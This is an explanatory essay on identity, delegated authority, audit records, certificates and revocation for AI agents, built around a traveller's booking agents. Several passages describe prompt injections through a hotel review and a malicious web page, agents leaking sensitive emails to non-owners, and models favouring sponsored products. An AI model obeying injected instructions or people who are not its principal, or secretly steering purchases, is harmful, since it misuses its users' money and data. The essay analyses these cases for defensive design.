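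The proposed 12 to 18 months seems optimistic for an upgrade that includes worldwide use of IPv6, since by the proposal's own figures only about 44% of traffic uses it and adoption has been slow. The case for faster revocation is stronger, because even a few minutes' delay may be too long if a hijacked agent can make thousands of purchases in that time.

One of Park and Siddique's principles is "evolution before replacement", which means adding a new protocol only if existing ones can't supply the necessary meaning, security, ease of deployment or scale. Raskar and colleagues say existing protocols lack the necessary scale, so the two papers disagree less about the principle than about whether a new protocol is needed yet. Park and Siddique also advise against any design that requires a single global registry of agents.

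In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which requested comments on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. It received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages attached. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), NIST's Ryan Galluzzo told a conference that more respondents favoured an evolutionary approach than a revolutionary one.

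This is useful evidence of what the industry will support but weaker evidence that existing standards will suffice, because NIST had asked specifically about applying those standards, and companies that already sell products based on them had good reason to reply. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviewed comments on a separate NIST request and found that commenters agreed the agency's existing identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. In October NIST published ten principles for agent identity systems, under which each agent has its own identity that others can trace to whoever launched it. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), NIST acknowledged that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

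DNS works well because most names change rarely, which lets resolvers reuse answers, and because each domain's owner manages its own part of the tree. Companies and the services they run have both features, so extending DNS to name them is reasonable. Individual agent instances often lack stable names, particularly when an operator copies them, lets them create other agents, changes their models or runs them very briefly.

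### Copies, sub-agents, new models and brief lives

Suppose the travel company copies the traveller's agent a thousand times to compare fares faster. If it copies the agent's private key as well, all thousand can sign as the same agent, and the airline can't tell them apart. For an agent ID to be unique, each copy needs a new key when it starts. ANS can put a thousand copies behind one name because it doesn't distinguish them. DNSid publishes a single current key for each agent, so the copies would have to share that key or each have a separate domain name. Registering each copy would also be slow. Courtney and colleagues set a target of 1,000 registrations an hour for a registration authority. At that rate, a thousand copies would take an hour and a million about six weeks.

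Not everyone needs to tell the copies apart. An airline that limits how many searches a customer can run should treat all thousand copies as one customer, so it needs to know the operator or the principal. Otherwise, the company could escape the limit by making more copies. An investigator who wants to find out which copy leaked a card number needs to identify the instance.

Sub-agents differ from copies because they have different tasks and often different permissions. The traveller's agent might start one helper to book the flight and another to deal with the hotel, perhaps on a different company's servers. If both used the parent's ID, a hotel that received an abusive message could not tell which helper had sent it. Separate IDs would identify the sender, but they wouldn't show that either helper was working for the traveller. Park and Siddique therefore want a verifiable record of each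 step of delegation, and a rule that no helper can receive more authority than its parent had.

An agent's behaviour may change when its model does, even if its name stays the same. If the hotel replaces the model behind its enquiries agent, the company is still responsible and the agent would keep its identity in DNSid, but a safety test of the old model may no longer apply. ANS deals with this by requiring a new version number, registration and identity certificate for every change to the software. The domain stays the same, so the agent's reputation can carry over, and the log links the new version to the old one.

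This depends on the hotel declaring the change, which it may not know about if it rents the model from a developer that updates it without notice. The log proves only which version the hotel registered, and Courtney and colleagues leave technical proof of the running software to future work. Park and Siddique suggest that a counterparty that cares about the software should ask for fresh evidence of what is running, though they warn that this evidence can't show that a model is correct or well-intentioned.

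The last case is an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds, long enough to check one price. A separate public registration makes little sense for it. Courtney and colleagues aim for a typical activation time of under 120 seconds, up to 6,000 times the agent's lifetime, and their sample DNS records let resolvers keep copies for an hour. NIST asked in a concept paper whether an agent's identity should be permanent or tied to a task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

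A more practical approach is to register the service publicly and let its operator identify the instances. The travel company would have a lasting name, and its systems would give each instance a number and a credential that expires almost immediately. NIST points to existing tools for this, including SPIFFE, a standard for giving credentials to running programs. The airline would see that instance 8841 of the travel company's service had checked a price, and could quote that number in a complaint.

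Only the travel company could then say what instance 8841 was and whom it was working for. If the company deleted or falsified its records, the number could be traced only to the company. A public register of every instance would reduce reliance on the company, but it could let websites track one person's agents from site to site. Park and Siddique therefore recommend against using the same identifier everywhere when one that works only between two parties would be enough.

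## Tracing an action back to a responsible person

Ana wants a long weekend in Porto. She gives her agent 800 euros to spend and lets it work until Friday. On Saturday she finds a charge for a hotel room that she says she never wanted. Anyone who looks into the charge has three claims to check, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Ana's agent made the booking.
2. Ana authorised that booking.
3. Ana, or somebody else, is answerable for it.

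An agent's action can be traced to an account without showing who requested it. Biometric Update's *Indicio*, about a webinar held by an identity company of that name, describes an imaginary traveller, Sarah, who gives a household assistant her frequent flyer login so that it can watch fares. One night the assistant redeems 120,000 of her miles. The airline can confirm that somebody used her login, but not whether the request came from Sarah, her husband or an intruder. In a real case from the same webinar, Delta Air Lines lets agents book through customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible, even when nobody can show what they authorised.

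### Identity binding and the internet provider

Chan and colleagues split identity binding into two steps, first verifying who a person or company is and then linking that identity to an agent, one of its instances, or its actions.

The closest equivalent on the internet is a provider's ability to tell a court which subscriber used an IP address. Suppose a website logs a threatening message from a certain address at 21:04. An investigator looks up which provider holds that address and serves the provider with a legal demand. The provider searches its records for the customer who had the address then and gives the investigator the name, which the website never has to learn. If many customers shared the address, the provider also needs the port number to tell their connections apart.

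This works because the provider bills its customers, keeps records of who had which address, and must obey court orders. But the provider can identify only who pays for the line, and a guest or a teenager may have sent the message.

A company that runs agents for paying customers is in a similar position, since it has their payment details and can record which instance worked for whom. But if someone runs an agent on a home computer, there may be no such company. A task may also pass through several companies that each hold part of the record. Chan and colleagues leave open how to create an equivalent of the provider's role for agents.

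Experian, the credit bureau, is developing a service that ties a verified consumer and their device to an agent and issues a token for each transaction, according to The Paypers' *Experian launches Agent Trust for agentic commerce*. Experian has given no release date.

Binding actions to a person is most useful against people who pretend to be many people. Chan and colleagues cite a fraudster who took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts. It is less clear which actions to bind. Linking every mouse click to a person is probably infeasible, so they suggest linking groups of actions may be better. Anyone who copies a file can also remove the link by stripping out the data attached to the file.

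### Access without a password

Proving that Ana authorised something requires a record of what she allowed. OAuth, a protocol now nearly two decades old, supplies a basic one. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, notes that most people have used it without knowing, for example when they let an application read their calendar. If Ana's agent needs access to her payment service, OAuth works like this:

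1. The agent sends Ana to the payment service's own login page, with a list of the access it wants.
2. Ana logs in there and approves the list. The agent never sees her password.
3. The service gives the agent a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for an access token.
4. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the service checks who issued it, what it permits and whether it has expired.

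The token is therefore a limited, temporary substitute for the password. The simplest kind works for anyone who holds it, including a thief. An extension to OAuth ties the token to a private key, so a thief would need the key as well.

A token can still hide the agent's involvement. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes an employee's agent that exports a customer list after reading a malicious web page. If the agent used the employee's token, the log shows what looks like a legitimate export by the employee. Password managers have a similar limitation. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* explains that 1Password can fill in a login for Anthropic's Claude without exposing the password to the model. However, the website may still record only a login by the account holder.

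An OAuth extension called token exchange, published in January 2020, lets one token identify two parties. The subject is the person who delegated the work, and the actor is the agent doing it. With both identified, a company can give the agent less access than the person has. According to Darinor, most agent systems still don't use token exchange.

### Ana's 800 euros

Suppose Ana's payment service issues the tokens and also makes the payments. Her trip agent handles the flights itself but passes the hotel search to a specialist agent run by another company. The two tokens would contain roughly this:

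| Field | Trip agent's token | Hotel agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Ana's payment service | Ana's payment service |
| Subject | Ana | Ana |
| Actor | Trip agent | Hotel agent, appointed by the trip agent |
| Valid at | Ana's payment service | Ana's payment service |
| Permitted use | Flights and lodging | Lodging |
| Limit | 800 euros | 300 euros |
| Expires | Friday, midnight | Friday, midnight |
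| May delegate further | Yes | No |

To get the second token, the trip agent sends its own token to the payment service and requests a more limited one. The service checks that no field in the new token exceeds the limits of the original, sets aside 300 euros and issues the new token.

The hotel agent then finds a room for 400 euros and asks the service to pay. Its token is genuine and hasn't expired, but the limit is 300 euros, so the service refuses. The hotel agent can't exchange its token for one with a higher limit either, because the same check applies. It has to go back to the trip agent, which could grant another 100 of its remaining 500 euros or ask Ana.

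Authority has to shrink or stay the same at each step because otherwise an agent could acquire powers that nobody gave it. Let *A*<sub>1</sub> be the set of actions that Ana permits, *A*<sub>2</sub> the set that her agent passes on, and so on. If every set lies inside the one before it, then *A*<sub>*n*</sub> lies inside *A*<sub>1</sub>, and the last agent can do only what Ana permitted, however long the chain is. If any step adds a power, this guarantee no longer holds for the agents after it.

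For a budget, the payment service also has to keep a running total of what the agents have spent and what it has set aside. Otherwise, the trip agent could give 300 euros to each of three helpers. Each grant would be smaller than 800 euros, but together they would come to 900.

Limits on delegated spending are easy to enforce while one company issues every token and makes every payment, but harder when the chain of delegation crosses companies. The Internet-Draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that often only the issuer enforces the reduction in authority at each step, and an outsider can't verify it from the token alone. The two organisations may also have no prior agreement about whose tokens to trust. If each agent passed along the whole series of signed grants, a hotel could compare them and see that an agent's limit of 300 is within the earlier limit of 800. It still couldn't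 see how much of the 800 was left.

The tokens also leave out most of what Ana wanted. They permit any lodging up to 300 euros, including a room in the wrong city. At a November webinar, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated how well existing public systems could answer the questions a government service would ask about an agent. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* gives the ratings:

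| What the service needs to know | Rating |
|---|---|
| Who is the person approving this? | Strong |
| On whose behalf is the agent acting? | Partial |
| May this person represent this company? | Weak |
| Does this particular action fall within the agent's authority? | To be built |

### What signatures and logs prove

A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed this exact message, and a tamper-evident log proves that an entry existed by a certain time and that nobody has changed it since. Neither proves that the agent was doing what its principal wanted.

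Suppose a hotel review contains hidden instructions for Ana's hotel agent to book an overpriced room for 290 euros. The agent obeys and signs the request with its usual key. The hijacked agent passes every check because the token is valid, the amount is within the limit, and the log records the booking accurately.

Agents can obey the wrong people. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) describes tests in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other sensitive data after someone who wasn't their owner made the request sound urgent. In another case, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner first but complied anyway. Signed logs would have attributed these acts to the right agents, but they would have shown that the acts were unauthorised only if they also recorded who had made the requests.

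The 300-euro limit is more useful here than the signature because it caps what Ana can lose through the hotel agent even if nobody notices the hijacking.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose recording more than the action itself. Their Internet-Draft has four kinds of record:

- Interaction records contain what the user asked for and approved, and conversations between agents.
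- Action records contain what an agent did, as seen at the point where the action took effect.
- Delegation records contain who gave authority to whom, with its limits.
- Authorization transition records contain each change in what an agent may do, such as an approval or an expiry.

All the records from one task carry the same trace number, and each refers to the event that led to it. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The request went from the user's agent to a booking agency's agent and then to an airline's agent. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of them to ask for a refund. An auditor who has those records can follow the request from one agent to the next and find where the requirement for a cheap flight was lost.

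Tracing an action to a responsible person depends on who keeps the records. An agent's records of its own actions may be useful to its operator, but outsiders have little reason to believe them. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want an independent service to keep the records, and the airline or hotel to record its own side of each request. A product from Traefik Labs applies part of this idea by letting outside witnesses check that a company hasn't rewritten or shortened its log, according to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026). The witnesses can only vouch for history they have already seen, and they can't check an event that was never logged.

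Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems their design doesn't solve: a service that refuses to record what happened, operators who all collude, and a model that is itself misaligned. The first seems most likely in an ordinary dispute, because a business that expects to lose has a reason to keep poor records.

### The discussions at IETF 127

The draft was part of the background to the Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT) session at IETF 127, the San Francisco meeting in November 2026. In *AUDIT*, Kühlewind (2026) had asked in May for a session that would lead to a working group, the kind of body that writes IETF standards. The IETF declined that request on 6 July.

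The November session was a "birds of a feather" meeting, where engineers discuss whether the IETF should take up a problem. The IETF agenda allotted 90 minutes and barred presentations of particular solutions. Speakers covered uses by consumers, by companies setting up cloud services, and in auditing speech and text. The longest slot was a 30-minute open discussion of the scope and proposed charter. The audit format is thus at a much earlier stage than OAuth, and its field names are still placeholders.

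In May, the engineer Kieran Sweeney asked on a mailing list for guidance on chains in which one step doesn't use OAuth. If Ana's hotel agent logs in to a hotel site with an ordinary cookie, the hotel's record may contain nothing about Ana or the trip agent. Since people commonly give agents their passwords, many real chains will have a step like this.

The OAuth group also met with the Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) group, which works on identities for running software. They discussed what an OAuth client identifier refers to. In Flanagan's account of the meeting, engineers have not always distinguished the identity of a piece of software from that of one running instance. Flanagan adds that knowing which software sent a request is little help in deciding whether to allow it, and that a service can verify an agent's authority without learning who granted it. A hotel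 could accept a token as proof that somebody has authorised 300 euros without learning Ana's name from it.

### One assistant, four clients

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that when many people use the same agent service, servers can identify the service but not the individual user. Trusted Agent Delegation, a proposal from November 2026, addresses this problem. It is backed by Cloudflare, which protects websites and delivers their pages, and Tools for Humanity, which makes World ID, a credential showing that its holder is a unique human.

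The proposal's example is Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. When one client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove which of them ordered it, because it dealt only with Ezra. When a bank notices that one client is guessing passwords through Ezra, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* lists four levels of identification that a website could require, depending on the risk:

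| Level | What the website can link | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No user, only the agent | Judge the agent as a whole |
| Session | Requests from one agent instance in one session | End that session without affecting other users |
| Account | One user's requests across sessions | Build trust in that user, or block them |
| Unique | One person's requests everywhere, through an outside credential | Allow high-risk actions |

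At the account level, the bank could ban one client and keep the other three. The company that runs the agent would also have to act on complaints about its users, as email providers act on reports of spam. Cloudflare plans to require evidence of this before granting an agent or its operator verified status.

The levels identify who made the request, but not what that person approved. If the client says that Ezra misunderstood, an account number won't settle the dispute. A token with limits like Ana's would help, but hers protects her only if she is willing to set a budget. The proposal refers to OAuth as one protocol to build on, but its backers doubt that narrow permissions will be enough, because agents usually ask for broad access and get it, and consumers may prefer an agent without limits to one that keeps stopping.

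The proposal mainly covers agents that run on someone else's computers. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) notes that it treats agents on the user's own machine separately. Both backers have a commercial interest in the proposal, since Tools for Humanity supplies a credential for the highest level and Cloudflare decides which agents count as verified on its network.

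### What linked records reveal

Flanagan objects that an agent's records can reveal what a person was trying to do as well as what they did. A browsing history might show that someone visited several airline sites. The instructions to an agent might show that the same person needed a flight that suited a medical condition, cost less than a certain amount and got them to a job interview without their employer finding out. None of the businesses involved needs all of this information, but someone who linked their records could piece it together.

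Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that tracing carries a real danger. A trace number that follows a task from company to company shows roughly how large the task is and who has taken part, even without the text of any conversation. They note that companies already use similar traces from ordinary software to profile accounts. Chan and colleagues think that identity binding may not be appropriate for some uses, such as whistleblowing.

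Engineers have several ways to reduce the exposure.

Ana's agent service could give each website a different number for her, called a **pairwise identifier**, for instance by computing it from a secret and the website's name. The airline and the hotel couldn't match their records by comparing these numbers, but the agent service could still look her up. The two companies could still match their records if she gave both the same email address or card number, as travellers usually do.

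**Selective disclosure.** The hotel agent could prove that it is allowed to spend 300 euros on lodging without revealing the 800-euro budget or the rest of the trip. Similarly, Kühlewind and Birkholz would let a public audit log hold only a hash of a conversation, with the text stored elsewhere under access controls. The entry would still reveal that something happened and when.

**Personhood credentials** prove that a real person is behind an agent without revealing which person, so they can limit fake accounts. In a related system called Privacy Pass, the issuer approves a token but cannot later link it to the person. But if a hotel suffers damage, an anonymous credential doesn't tell it whom to pursue. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* also quotes a warning that once websites can check anonymous proofs, "what gets proven can expand".

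**Intermediaries.** Of the four options, only an intermediary that works like the internet provider hides Ana's name and still lets a court find her. But such a company would know a great deal. In the Indicio webinar, Trevor Butterworth, an Indicio vice-president, objected that whoever runs a central list of agents sees every booking, can charge for each check and can cut agents off if its service goes down. Indicio sells an alternative, but the objection is fair. Chan and colleagues don't say who may ask an intermediary for a name, or on what grounds.

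Using pairwise numbers for websites and an intermediary for courts would suit Ana's trip fairly well, but it would hide little from the agent service, which has to read her instructions to carry them out.

### Who answers for the agent

Suppose the records are complete and everyone can read them. Ana asked for a quiet room near the river, and the hotel agent booked a noisy one by the motorway because its model misread a map. The hotel supplied the room the agent ordered. The agent service's terms exclude liability for mistakes, and the model's developer has no contract with Ana, so she pays for the mistake even though everyone knows how it happened.

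Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) warn of this outcome in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*. When actions pass through chains of agents, platforms and tools, they write, "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice." They ask who decides how to divide responsibility, and what choice people have when powerful companies set the terms. They propose making delegation visible and easy to withdraw, with a clear line back to the person or organisation that authorised each act. That would help where the line is missing, but in Ana's case it exists and leads to her, so she also needs a rule that lets her recover the loss from somebody else.

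The obvious legal model is agency law, which governs people who act for others, such as estate agents and brokers. In the United States, a principal bears the consequences of what an agent does within the scope of its authority, including honest mistakes. In return, the agent owes the principal loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and is liable for breaching these duties. An agent who commits fraud or acts negligently is also personally liable to the people harmed.

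Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents don't fit this arrangement. The law assumes pairs, with one principal and one agent at each link. An AI agent's behaviour depends on several parties at once:

| Party | What it controls | Why it is hard to treat as Ana's legal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Training and built-in rules | Doesn't know that Ana's trip exists |
| App developer | Standing instructions, memory and choice of tools | Can't fully control the model, and may have its own commercial partners |
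| Tool provider | Search results, maps and prices | Supplies information without agreeing to act for Ana |
| User | The request and the budget | Is the principal, but can't see or change the rest |

The agent can't fill the role, because it has no money to pay damages and no reputation or freedom to lose. The law makes employers liable for their employees' acts at work, but Cheong and colleagues think this rule fits AI deployments poorly. Loyalty is also a problem. They cite a study of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A human broker who did this in secret would be in breach of duty. If an agent did it, Ana might never find out, and if she did, she might not know whether to blame the model maker or the app developer.

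Part of the problem is missing evidence, which audit records could help supply. If they show that the map tool returned the right location and the model misread it, Ana can at least rule out the tool provider. They help less with dividing blame between a model maker and an app developer when instructions from both shaped the same decision.

Courts may not need to treat the AI as a legal agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law adopted by nearly every US state, already allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. Hadfield and colleagues think existing tort and property law can hold the people and companies behind agents accountable. This works well for the hotel, which can treat the booking as Ana's, but less well for Ana, who still has to show that a particular company was at fault. Cheong and colleagues want the law to spread liability across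 the companies that supply the agent, and want those companies to disclose more about its limits.

The parties could also settle some of this in advance. The American Arbitration Association and a group of companies have introduced a Legal Context Protocol, which lets agents find and verify a deal's terms, its governing law and how to resolve disputes. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that its makers present it as a layer separate from the systems that identify who acted. The protocol makes the terms easier to find, but the stronger party can still write them. Delta's rule puts responsibility on the customer, but 65% of the 2,026 US adults surveyed in November by the fraud-prevention company SEON said they would hold the company behind the agent responsible for fraud, Biometric Update reported.

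## Issuing and revoking certificates for agents

Ana's trip agent passed the hotel search to another company's agent without knowing how well that agent read maps. Chan and colleagues propose agent certificates that would let a counterparty check such facts beforehand. They compare these certificates with the ones websites use, whose issuers vouch for very little.

### How a website gets a certificate

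Web certificates rely on digital signatures. A site's owner generates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key. The owner signs messages with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check a signature but not to produce one.

Suppose the Lisbon hotel wants a certificate for hotel.example:

1. The hotel sends its public key and domain name to a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that issues certificates.
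2. The CA replies with a random value, which the hotel publishes on its website or in its DNS records.
3. The CA looks for the value. If it is there, the CA signs a statement containing the name, the public key and an expiry date.
4. When a browser connects, the hotel's server sends this certificate and signs some data from that connection with its private key.
5. The browser checks the server's signature, the name and the dates. It also checks that the CA's signature leads back to a root certificate, one of a set that the browser's maker has chosen to trust.

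An attacker who diverts traffic with a false BGP route could fool a CA that checks for the value from only one location. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on rules, therefore requires CAs to check from several locations, according to The Hacker News' *Google Chrome to Distrust Two Certificate Authorities Over Compliance and Conduct Issues* (2025).

The certificate shows only that whoever runs the server controls hotel.example. The certificate authority does not check whether the hotel has any rooms, and the owner of a look-alike domain can get an equally valid certificate.

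A machine can check this narrow claim in seconds. CAs also have a strong reason to check it, since browser makers can put them out of business. Chrome stopped trusting certificates that Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock issued after 31 July 2025. Google cited compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust sold its certificate business after Google, Apple and Mozilla decided to stop trusting it as a CA.

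### Which claims about an agent an issuer can check

Chan and colleagues suggest claims about an agent's tools, autonomy, handling of sensitive information and capabilities. An issuer could check part of each today:

| Claim | What an issuer can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which permissions the operator's software enforces | Everything the agent could do with a general tool, such as a web browser |
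| Autonomy | Whether the software blocks certain actions until a person approves them | Whether that person reads the request before approving it |
| Sensitive information | Whether the operator's software deletes data after use | Whether a tool provider or another agent has kept a copy |
| Capabilities | How one version scores on a set of tests | The most the agent could do, or what it could do after later changes |

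The parts that can be checked mostly concern the ordinary software around the model, which an auditor can read and test. The other parts depend on how the model or a person will behave, or on computers someone else owns. Chan and colleagues think a certificate should contain only what science can establish, and they doubt that anyone can usefully say whether an agent will ever break a safety rule.

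Testing can support a weaker claim. Suppose an auditor tries 10,000 prompt injections and the agent never leaks a card number. If the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true leak rate was below about 3 in 10,000. That would still allow up to about 300 leaks in a million attacks, and real attackers look for cases the auditor missed.

Claims about an agent's capabilities are harder to keep current. Chan and colleagues suggest that a user might want an agent to deal only with agents no more capable than itself, since more capable ones may be better at prompt injection. But an operator can add tools or train the model further after the agent is tested. To account for such changes, an issuer would probably have to study the agent's logs, and doing so without exposing users' data is an unsolved problem.

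### Remote attestation

An operator could also have one agent tested and then run another. Remote attestation makes this harder by giving outsiders evidence of what software a distant machine is running.

A chip in the operator's server computes hashes of the software as it loads, and this software can include the model's weights. The airline, or a service it trusts, sends the server a new random number. The chip signs this number and the hashes with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. The airline then compares the hashes with those of the version that the auditor tested. Because the random number is new each time, the operator can't reuse an old signature.

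If the hashes match, the airline knows the tested version is running, but not whether it will behave well. A hash identifies a model exactly, but nobody can predict from the model's billions of numbers how it will respond to every web page. Hidden instructions in a hotel review arrive after the chip has measured the software, so a hijacked agent still produces the same hashes. Park and Siddique therefore bar protocols from using attestation as a substitute for authorisation.

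Many agents also use a model on the developer's servers. The operator's chip can't measure that model, so the developer would have to provide attestation too. And the operator often has physical access to the chip. In 2025, researchers in the United States extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. A dishonest operator could use such a key to sign false hashes.

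### Two failures of vouching

TRUSTe, now TrustArc, sold privacy seals to websites. In a 2009 study, the economist Benjamin Edelman checked its customers against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as harmful downloads and junk email. About 5.4% of the sites with a seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites tested. Chan and colleagues cite this as a case of adverse selection, in which the sites that seek a seal are worse than average. A dishonest site has more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's checks did little to keep such sites out. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission said that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised.

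Edelman did not find the same problem with a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which vetted applicants more carefully. His findings are therefore evidence against lax issuers more than against certification in general. Agent operators will probably pay for their own certificates, as TRUSTe's customers did, and no group can yet punish an issuer that approves everyone, as browser makers can on the web.

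In the summer of 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, to issue at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Browsers accepted the Google certificate because any CA they trust can vouch for any name, even if the name's owner has never dealt with that CA. The security firm Fox-IT found that browsers at about 300,000 IP addresses, almost all in Iran, had checked the certificate's status with DigiNotar, a sign that someone was intercepting their traffic.

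DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but didn't make it public. The news came out in late August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of keys it would accept for Google's sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks.

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record new certificates. The logs use the same kind of hash tree as the Agent Name Service. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack evidence that a log received them. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, though a CA can still issue a false certificate.

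A log of agent certificates would catch fewer false claims than a log of website certificates. Google can recognise a false certificate for google.com, but nobody outside the hotel's company is well placed to tell whether its agent deletes card numbers, as the company claims. The log would still show who made the claim and when, which could help a victim if the numbers leaked.

### Why revocation is weak on the web

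A CA may need to revoke a certificate before it expires, for instance if someone steals the private key. Revocation doesn't change the copy on the server, so each browser has to learn of it another way. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes two options: the browser can ask the CA about each certificate, or it can keep a list of revoked ones.

In Firefox, asking the CA whether a certificate had been revoked delayed connections by a median of 100 milliseconds and told the CA which site the user was about to visit, usually over an unencrypted connection. If no answer came, browsers generally connected anyway, because refusing would have let one faulty server at a CA cut off every site that depended on it. An attacker with a stolen key could therefore avoid the check by blocking the request.

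A full list of revoked certificates avoids these problems but used to be too large. In 2025, some thirty years after the first web certificates, Firefox began using a compressed list that covers every revoked certificate in the public logs. The list updates every 12 hours and uses about 300 kilobytes of data a day. Mozilla's *Fast, private and secure (pick three)* reports that other browsers store only a small fraction of revocations.

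The usual answer to failed revocation is to make certificates expire sooner. The CA/Browser Forum voted 29 to 0 to reduce the maximum life of a web certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to Monitor's *Upravljavci spletnih strani bodo morali vsak drugi mesec posodabljati certifikat*. If revocation fails, a thief who steals a key at a random moment can use it for half the certificate's life on average, which was 199 days under the 398-day limit and will be about 24 under the 47-day limit.

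Agents need certificate lifetimes much shorter than 47 days. A hijacked agent that made one purchase a second could make about four million purchases in that time, but only 300 in five minutes.

However, a million agent instances with five-minute credentials would need 288 million of them a day. That is about fourteen times the average number of new certificates issued daily for the whole web in November 2026, based on the month's total of 629.3 million in Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026). Operators would have to issue most of these credentials themselves, and if an operator's issuing system went down for more than five minutes, all of that operator's agents would stop.

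An auditor can't repeat a safety test every five minutes, so certificates about an agent's properties have to last longer. Issuers need a way to revoke them if the operator changes the model or the auditor finds a mistake. Chan and colleagues leave open when an issuer should revoke a certificate, and note that claims about future behaviour may become less reliable the longer an agent runs.

### Revoking authority while an agent is working

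A website can replace a revoked certificate and carry on. An agent may lose its authority halfway through a purchase. Park and Siddique require agent protocols to define what revocation does to tasks that are proposed, accepted, executing or completed, but they don't prescribe the answers. Suppose Ana falls ill on Thursday and withdraws her agents' authority. For the hotel booking, sensible rules might be:

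| State of the task | Where the booking stands | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has asked for a room and the hotel hasn't replied | The hotel refuses the request |
| Accepted | The hotel is holding a room but nobody has paid | The hotel releases the room, and Ana's payment service frees the 300 euros it set aside |
| Executing | The payment is under way | The service stops it if it safely can, or else completes the booking and tells Ana |
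| Completed | Ana has paid and has a booking | The booking stands, but the agent can't make another |

A task already running needs the most care, because stopping it between payment and confirmation could leave Ana with neither the money nor the room. Cancelling a completed booking would be a new action, subject to the hotel's terms.

A revocation notice should give the reason for the revocation and the time from which the key was unsafe, as lists of revoked web certificates can. If a thief had been using an agent's key since Tuesday, for example, a hotel should review what it accepted from that agent on Wednesday.

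Notices also take time to arrive. If the hotel refreshes its information every five minutes, it could accept a booking four minutes after Ana withdrew her permission. Park and Siddique want protocols to limit how long a service can rely on old information. The parties would also need a rule for who pays for bookings made during the delay.

Ana's hotel agent has its own token, which remains valid until midnight on Friday if she revokes only the trip agent's token. Park and Siddique say that revoking a parent's authority should cancel or limit any authority that depends on it. Ana's payment service can do this easily because it issued both tokens. It can record which token came from which and refuse a payment if Ana has revoked any token higher in the chain.

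When the chain crosses several companies, short credential lifetimes can help end the authority of agents further down. Suppose each credential lasts *L* minutes, and each agent can renew its helper's credential as long as its own is valid. Just before its own credential expires, a revoked agent could give its helper another *L* minutes. The helper could do the same for the next agent, so the *n*th agent in the chain might keep its authority for *nL* minutes, or 20 minutes with five-minute credentials and four agents. If no credential can outlast the one above it, every agent in the chain loses its authority within *L* minutes, however long the chain is.

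### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

Certificates, delegation tokens and attestation all depend on signatures that can't be forged without the private key. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced jointly that tests of their unreleased models had separately exposed mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws don't extend to NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

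The statement doesn't give the affected algorithms, the methods or the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell whether attackers could forge signatures or how much an attack would cost. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to publish. Withholding the methods gives defenders time but leaves them guessing which systems to replace first. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, written without inside information, assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used public-key system.

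From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting CAs' keys that use P-256, a common elliptic-curve standard, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*. CAs with such keys signed 27.5% of new certificates in November, Infobae reported. Neither AI company has said that P-256 is affected. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, quoted in CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, saw no sign that the browser makers believed anyone could break P-256 in practice.

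A broken signature algorithm would do more damage than a stolen key. An attacker could forge signatures for any key of that type, including a CA's, without breaking into any system. Revoking a key and issuing another of the same type wouldn't help. Systems that rely on signatures need cryptographic agility, the ability to replace their algorithms quickly.
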